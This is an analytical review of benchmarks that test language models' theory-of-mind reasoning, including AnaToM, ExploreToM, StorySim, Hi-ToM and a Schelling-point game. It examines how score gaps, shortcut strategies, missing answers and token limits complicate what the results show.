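Correct labels don't explain why a model got a question wrong. Suppose it gets "Where does Sally think the milk is?" wrong. It may have lost track of the milk or forgotten that Sally left the room. It may have followed all of that but failed to work out what she believes, or it may have run out of space before answering. These errors all lower the score equally, but only the failure to work out what Sally believes is a failure to reason about beliefs.

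### Easy facts and hard beliefs in AnaToM

Suzuki and colleagues tested four models on 7,000 AnaToM stories and published the results in December 2025:

| Question | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 70.8% | 92.9% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Reality | 97.1% | 88.3% | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| First order, true belief | 45.1% | 52.0% | 57.4% | 82.9% |
| First order, false belief | 40.4% | 27.5% | 29.7% | 74.1% |
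| Second order, true belief | 27.2% | 35.6% | 42.6% | 69.4% |
| Second order, false belief | 35.9% | 55.4% | 3.7% | 54.6% |

GPT-4.1-mini almost always answered correctly when asked where the object was and where it had been, but it got only 54.6% of the second-order false-belief questions right. Mistakes about the object's location therefore can't explain the low score, but mistakes about who was in the room when the object moved could, because neither control question covers that.

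The models also had little room to reason in writing, because the prompt asked for the answer alone and the program cut responses off after 50 tokens. They might do much better if they could reason before answering.

The true-belief scores are surprisingly low. The answer to a first-order true-belief question is the object's actual location. GPT-4o-mini gave that location 99.3% of the time when asked directly, but only 57.4% of the time when asked where a well-informed character thinks the object is. A program that always named the object's current container would get every first-order true-belief question right and every false-belief question wrong, for an average of 50%. GPT-4o-mini averaged 44% across the two kinds of question, Llama-3-8B 43% and Llama-3-70B 40%. Only GPT-4.1-mini, at 78.5%, did better than this program would.

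Faulty items may account for some of the errors. The prompt doesn't specify whether somebody who walks into a room can see what is in the containers, so a careful reader could disagree with some labels. But GPT-4.1-mini got 82.9% of the first-order true-belief items right. Unless many of its correct answers were lucky, at most about a sixth of these items can be faulty, so most of GPT-4o-mini's errors on them must come from the model. It may have learned from Sally–Anne stories that a question about what somebody thinks usually has an outdated answer. The paper doesn't break down the wrong answers, so this is only a guess.

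Suzuki and colleagues don't report any human scores for AnaToM. An easy first step would be to show a few people the true-belief items that GPT-4.1-mini got wrong. If they gave the same answers as the model, the problem would be in the items.

### More people, objects or containers

AnaToM's main purpose was to find out what makes a story hard. These are GPT-4.1-mini's scores in the base setting, which has three agents, three objects and three containers, and in settings that raise one of those numbers to five:

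| Question | Base | Five agents | Five objects | Five containers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order, true belief | 85.4% | 78.2% | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| First order, false belief | 77.0% | 63.8% | 76.8% | 76.8% |
| Second order, true belief | 72.0% | 63.0% | 75.5% | 67.8% |
| Second order, false belief | 57.6% | 51.3% | 52.3% | 54.9% |

Adding two agents to a story lowered scores by about nine points, averaged over the four kinds of question. Adding two containers lowered them by about two points, and adding two objects by less than one. Reality questions, which ask about the facts of the story, stayed easy. GPT-4.1-mini answered only about 21 of the 7,000 wrong, so even if all of those errors came from the five-agent stories, its score on reality questions in those stories would be 98%.

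The main text illustrates the effect of extra agents with the drop from 57.6% to 51.3% on second-order false beliefs. This is the weakest example available, because extra objects lowered the same score almost as much. First-order false beliefs show the difference between adding agents and adding objects far better.

On StorySim, by contrast, Getachew and Saparov found that adding characters hardly affected GPT-4's or R1's scores on first-order belief questions. StorySim's stories always had 100 events, so more characters meant fewer events for each, and the extra characters didn't affect the answer. In AnaToM, an extra agent may be beside the object and have beliefs that the model must track. Adding characters therefore doesn't always make a story harder, and the effect probably depends on what the characters see.

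Scores also depended on the order of events. GPT-4o-mini scored under 1% on second-order false beliefs when a change of room was followed by both object moves in a row. GPT-4.1-mini handled those sequences fairly well. Its lowest score on first-order false beliefs, 60.5%, came from stories that alternated between moves and changes of room. Suzuki and colleagues think it had trouble switching between what a character sees now and what they remember. The unstated rule about seeing into containers could also have lowered this score, since these stories end with somebody changing rooms, but GPT-4.1-mini scored 77.7% on another sequence that ends the same way.

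### When everyone would give the same answer

ExploreToM's results seem to point the other way. A question to which everybody in the story would give the same answer should be easier, because a model can usually answer it by reporting the facts. In December 2024, Sclar and colleagues reported that models did worse on such questions:

| Model | Answers differ between people | Everyone has the same answer |
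|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 49% | 31% |
| Mixtral | 45% | 26% |

Sclar and colleagues attribute this to trouble with state tracking, or keeping track of the facts, but the search that selected the stories may explain part of the gap. A model might give the same answer for every character. If three characters share a belief, that model gets all three questions right or all three wrong, but if their beliefs differ, its answer will usually be right for at least one of them. A search for stories with the lowest accuracy will therefore tend to find ones where the characters share a belief and the model gets every question about it wrong.

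These questions also still ask what someone thinks. This matters because, in AnaToM, GPT-4o-mini could identify where the object was but often answered incorrectly when the question involved a character's belief. To test state tracking alone, a designer has to ask about the state of the world without mentioning anyone's beliefs. Running the same questions on a random sample of ExploreToM stories would show how much of the gap comes from the search.

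### Matching each belief question with a fact question

StorySim comes closer to separating the two abilities. Its second-order stories have Bob, Charlie and Alice meet, after which Bob and Charlie see where Alice goes. Getachew and Saparov then ask about that event in three ways:

- **Belief:** Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?
- **People:** When Bob and Charlie were in the same room as Alice, where did Alice go?
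- **Objects:** When two objects were in the same room as a third, where did somebody move the third?

The first two questions have the same answer. The fact question specifies which event to find, but for the belief question the model has to work out that this event matters. In every story, 30 steps separate the movement Bob saw from the one that made his belief false.

Most models did better on the question about people than on the belief question. GPT-5.4, the newest model tested, did poorly only on the belief questions, so it could evidently find the right event when the question specified what to look for. This result is stronger evidence of trouble with beliefs than AnaToM's gap, because the fact question here covers the people as well as the place.

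However, GPT-4, R1 and Llama-3.2 did better on the belief question than on the fact question about people, which would be odd if the belief question only added a step. The fact question may be harder to understand than it looks. For example, everyone starts in the hallway, so "when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as Alice" could refer to more than one occasion.

Every model except GPT-4 did better with people than with objects. Getachew and Saparov suggest that models track people more accurately. But the wording also changes, from people walking to somebody moving things, and the stories about moving things are stranger.

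A designer who wants to locate a failure more precisely could ask four questions about the milk story, each in a separate conversation so that one answer doesn't help with the next:

| Question | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|
| Where is the milk now? | The model lost track of the milk. |
| Was Sally in the kitchen when Anne moved it? | It lost track of Sally. |
| Where was the milk when Sally last saw it? | It couldn't combine the two. |
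| Where does Sally think the milk is? | If the other three answers are right, it didn't apply the facts to her belief. |

### Wrong answers and missing answers

GPT-4's most common error on StorySim was to reply that there was "not enough information" or something similar, while R1's was to run out of space. Getachew and Saparov counted both as mistakes. GPT-4's reply went against the prompt, which stated that every question had an answer, but it may still have been reasonable. If Bob last saw Alice many events ago, in a building where people keep changing rooms, a real person in his position might well say that he has no idea where she is now.

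Missing answers can create trends that have little to do with beliefs. R1 improved on first-order questions when Bob's belief stayed true for longer, but most of the gain came from running out of space less often. Reporting right, wrong and missing answers separately is safer. If a model gives 60 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 30 refusals, its accuracy is 60%, but 86% of the answers it gave were right. Neither number is enough alone, since a model might refuse mainly the hard questions.

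Apart from missing answers, the most common mistake was the "first common location" error. If Bob and Alice meet in room 4 and Bob sees Alice leave for room 3, the right answer is room 3, but models often gave room 4. OpenAI's o3-mini had the best first-order scores in that experiment but the worst second-order scores, largely because of this error.

Getachew and Saparov attribute the error to models memorizing the first place where the characters meet. The models may instead have missed the rule in the prompt that people see where someone goes when they leave a room. Without that rule, room 4 is the last place Bob knows Alice was. Asking "Does Bob know which room Alice went to?" would help tell the two explanations apart.

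The kind of wrong answer can be informative in simpler tests too. In the false-belief experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, models had to estimate how likely a character was to look in each container. GPT-5 was nearly perfect on it in March 2026. GPT-4o-mini spread its probabilities across the containers, as if the question were where the object could be. GPT-4o sometimes gave 100% to the container that now stood where the correct one had been, which suggests it treated the character as remembering the position rather than the container. Both answers earn a low score, but they call for different follow-up questions.

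### What training on generated stories teaches

If a model trains on generated stories and then does better on a different test, it may have learned something general about beliefs. Sclar and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 79,700 ExploreToM questions and published these results in December 2024:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 68% | 95% |
| Hi-ToM | 30% | 59% |
| BigToM | 75% | 81% |
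| OpenToM (scored from 0 to 1) | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| FANToM | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The largest gains came on the tests most like the training data. In ToMi, as in the ExploreToM training stories, people enter and leave rooms and move objects. FANToM consists of long conversations that characters join and leave. Sclar and colleagues attribute the weaker result on FANToM to its length, since a conversation can exceed 1,000 tokens and the training examples had at most 300. FANToM's strict scores may also hide progress because they require a model to get a whole set of questions right. A model near zero could improve on many separate questions without raising its score.

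Sclar and colleagues also trained five versions of the model, each with a different share of stories that had at least one question whose answer depended on the person. The version trained only on such stories did best on ToMi. Random stories mostly lack such questions, so they would make poor training data.

Sarangi and Salam got less encouraging results in July 2025, using reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model with 900 examples from each set. Training on ExploreToM raised the model's ExploreToM score from 57.5% to 85.1%, but its Hi-ToM score fell from 44.4% to 37.1%. The two teams used different models, methods and amounts of data, so it's hard to say which difference reversed the effect on Hi-ToM.

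Their FANToM result is clearer. Training raised the model's score on FANToM's yes-or-no questions from 27% to 91.5%. But when they asked it to list the characters who knew a given fact in the same kind of conversation, it scored 41%, slightly below the untrained model's 43%. A model that had learned to track who knew what should have been able to list them.

Sarangi and Salam also trained separate models on single orders of Hi-ToM question, which allows a check on the earliest-leaver shortcut. In stories without conversation, a model can do well by always naming the container the object was in when the first person left. The table compares this strategy's expected scores with those of the model trained only on fourth-order questions:

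| Order of question | Expected from the shortcut | Trained on fourth order only |
|---|---|---|
| First | 44% | 35% |
| Second | 61% | 52.5% |
| Third | 78% | 73% |
| Fourth | 90% | 86% |

The model's scores closely follow the pattern the shortcut would produce, but are all a little lower, as one would expect if some of the test stories included lies, which break the shortcut. Before training, the model had scored 66% on first-order questions, so training on the deepest questions apparently taught it to ignore whom a question was about.

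Training on first-order questions had the opposite effect, producing a model that scored 75% at first order and only 27.5% at fourth. The shortcut is usually wrong on first-order questions, so the rewards would have taught the model to pay attention to the person named. The accuracy of the model trained on orders one to three rose with every order. It may have used the full version of the shortcut, which bases the answer on whichever named person left first.

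This doesn't prove that the models used these rules. Sarangi and Salam attribute the reversed order of difficulty to patterns in the data without identifying any. But the earliest-leaver shortcut predicts both the direction and the approximate size of the effect, and suddenly mastering fourth-order beliefs wouldn't explain why first-order accuracy collapsed.

### Ullman's altered stories

Researchers worried about shallow success on these tests before they began training models on them. In early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models could pass false-belief tests at the level of nine-year-old children. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) tested GPT-3.5, the best model in Kosinski's study, on slightly altered versions of his stories.

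One story has a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate." Sam, who can't see inside, reads the label and should think the bag contains chocolate. Ullman changed the story so that she should no longer think so:

| Change | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend she believes has told her it is popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

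In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. When Ullman asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 gave the basket a probability of 99%, although Mark had moved the cat himself.

Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than a high average. If a machine answers a hundred small multiplication problems but can't do 213 × 261, nobody should conclude that it has almost learned to multiply. This is a good argument about whether a model has a general method. But the failures don't show how often the model will fail, because Ullman chose the changes to expose them.

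Some of the altered stories are also less clear than they look. The one about Mark ends with the statement that he and John don't know what happened in the room while they were away. This is true of Mark, who moved the cat before he left, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that he doesn't know about the move. Even an extra space before one sentence in the transparent-bag story changed GPT-3.5's prediction of the food Sam loves from popcorn to chocolate.

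GPT-3.5 is long out of date. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5, on Sally–Anne stories and concluded that reasoning makes performance more robust. It left out the larger benchmarks because they would have cost too much to run.

A generator can apply Ullman's method systematically. For every story with closed containers, it can produce a second version with glass ones, recompute the answers, and give credit only if the model gets both versions right. A model that always named the original container could score 50% on the separate questions but would score 0% on the pairs.

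### Whether predicting people is enough

A model might pass all of Ullman's variations and still not use what it knows. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) call theory-of-mind benchmarks "broken" for language models. They distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting what others will do, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting one's own behavior to them. We assume the two go together in people, but Riemer and colleagues argue that we can't assume this of language models, and that most tests measure only the literal kind.

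Their evidence comes from rock, paper, scissors. A model plays 100 rounds against an opponent that makes the same move every time. In separate prompts, the researchers ask the model to predict the opponent's next move and to choose its own. They measure its play by regret per round, meaning how far its reward falls short of the best possible:

$$\frac{\Delta}{T}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t^{*}-r_t\right)$$

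Here $T$ is the number of rounds, $r_t$ is the model's reward in round $t$, and $r_t^{*}$ is the reward from the best response. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so regret is 0 for perfect play and about 1 for random play.

Meta's Llama-2-70B predicted 96.8% of the opponent's moves, but its regret was 0.97, barely better than random. If it had acted on its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.05. Mixtral's predictions were similar, but its regret was lower, at 0.54. These models date from 2023, so the numbers don't describe current models.

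The experiment shows that good predictions don't guarantee good decisions, which is a narrower claim than that the tests are "broken." A designer therefore shouldn't present a story score as a measure of how well a model will work with people. But a story test can measure prediction, and it can include questions about false beliefs, which this game doesn't involve. A simple program that learned from its rewards which moves worked best had a regret of 0.08, lower than any language model's, even though it had no notion of a mind. Riemer and colleagues accept this consequence because they define theory of mind by behavior, but the game gives little evidence of whether a model can work out what Sally believes.

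The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) also draws this distinction, calling it the "knowing-doing gap", and accepts that what models say about others is a poor predictor of how the models themselves act.

### A game that depends on who knows what

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a game in which players have to use what they know about each other's knowledge. It relies on Schelling points, choices that people can agree on without communicating because they stand out to all of them. Two copies of a model each get a profession and the same four words, and they win if they choose the same word.

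In one example, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle," "scalpel," "fabric" and "stitches." The expected choice depends on who knows what:

| What the players know | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | stitches | It suits both. |
| Only the tailor knows the other's profession | scalpel | The surgeon can't adjust, so the tailor has to. |
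| Neither knows the other's profession | bicycle | It favors neither profession. |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choices nearly 100% of the time in the first two conditions. When neither player knew the other's profession, it did poorly unless prompted to think about what the other player knew. Most of the other 13 models made the expected choices only about 20–30% of the time when one player knew more than the other. That is still better than chance, since two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word about 6% of the time.

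The models' written reasoning shows both kinds of failure. They often got the other player's knowledge wrong. In other games they described it correctly but still chose badly, the gap that worried Riemer and colleagues.

The expected answers are open to argument, especially when neither player knows the other's profession. A tailor who sees "scalpel" and "stitches" on the list might guess that the other player is a surgeon. If the surgeon reasons the same way about "fabric," both could choose "stitches" and win, but the researchers would count that as an accidental match. The study has no human baseline to show what people would do. Gemini 3.1 Pro also generated the scenarios and judged the models' reasoning, so the choices it treated as obvious may have been unusually easy for it to predict. Rocca and colleagues describe the work as a pilot, with only ten scenarios, and plan to expand it.

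### Scores published by late 2026

Published scores on the older generated tests lag well behind the best models. These are among the more recent ones:

| Published | Test | Model | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | ToMi | Llama-3.1-8B trained on ExploreToM | 95% | Sclar and colleagues |
| December 2024 | ExploreToM, stories selected to be hard for GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 61% | Sclar and colleagues |
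| July 2025 | ExploreToM | Qwen2.5-7B trained on ExploreToM | 85% | Sarangi and Salam |
| May 2026 | ToMi | OSCToM-8B | 79.5% | Srishty and colleagues |

Srishty and colleagues report that OSCToM-8B, a model trained on stories from the OSCToM generator, also scored 76% on FANToM, against 0.2% for the model trained on ExploreToM. They give the difference as 378 percentage points, but it is about 76. The comparison may be wrong for another reason. Untrained models of similar size score 0.3% on FANToM in one paper and over 20% in another, so the papers evidently use different questions or scoring rules.

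*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, March 2026) gives the most detailed recent results for Hi-ToM. OpenAI's o3 scored 75%, DeepSeek-V3 69%, GPT-4o 61% and R1 55%. All four models date from 2024 or 2025. R1's low score is surprising because R1, like o3, is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. But o3 seemed to do worse with more reasoning, scoring 84% at its lowest effort setting and 69% at its highest.

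Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning tends to collapse on theory-of-mind questions. But they limited responses to 2,048 tokens wherever they could. English text averages roughly four characters per token, so the limit falls at around 8,000 characters. R1's errors were concentrated in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, many of which may have been cut off. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 48% with unrestricted reasoning and 71% when the researchers stopped it at 1,500 tokens and made it answer. This gain is consistent with the model having run out of space. Repeating the test with a much higher limit would show whether any real collapse remains.

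Reasoning models also did better when Gong and colleagues removed Hi-ToM's 15 answer options. They think the models had been matching options to the story instead of working out the answer. Checking 15 options one by one also takes up space, so the limit may have contributed here too.

Newer models have less trouble with the standard tasks. Tong and colleagues reported in January 2026 that GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored above 80% on CogToM overall. On tasks that earlier benchmarks already covered, the 22 models' average score was most often between 90% and 100%. Scores were still about 15 points lower on second-order false beliefs than on first-order ones.

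BigToM is still hard for some recent non-frontier models. In *Jev-ToM* (October 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered about two-thirds of BigToM's belief questions correctly, while guessing between the two options would get half right. The questions themselves could account for some of the errors, since people missed 18% to 28% of BigToM's backward questions.
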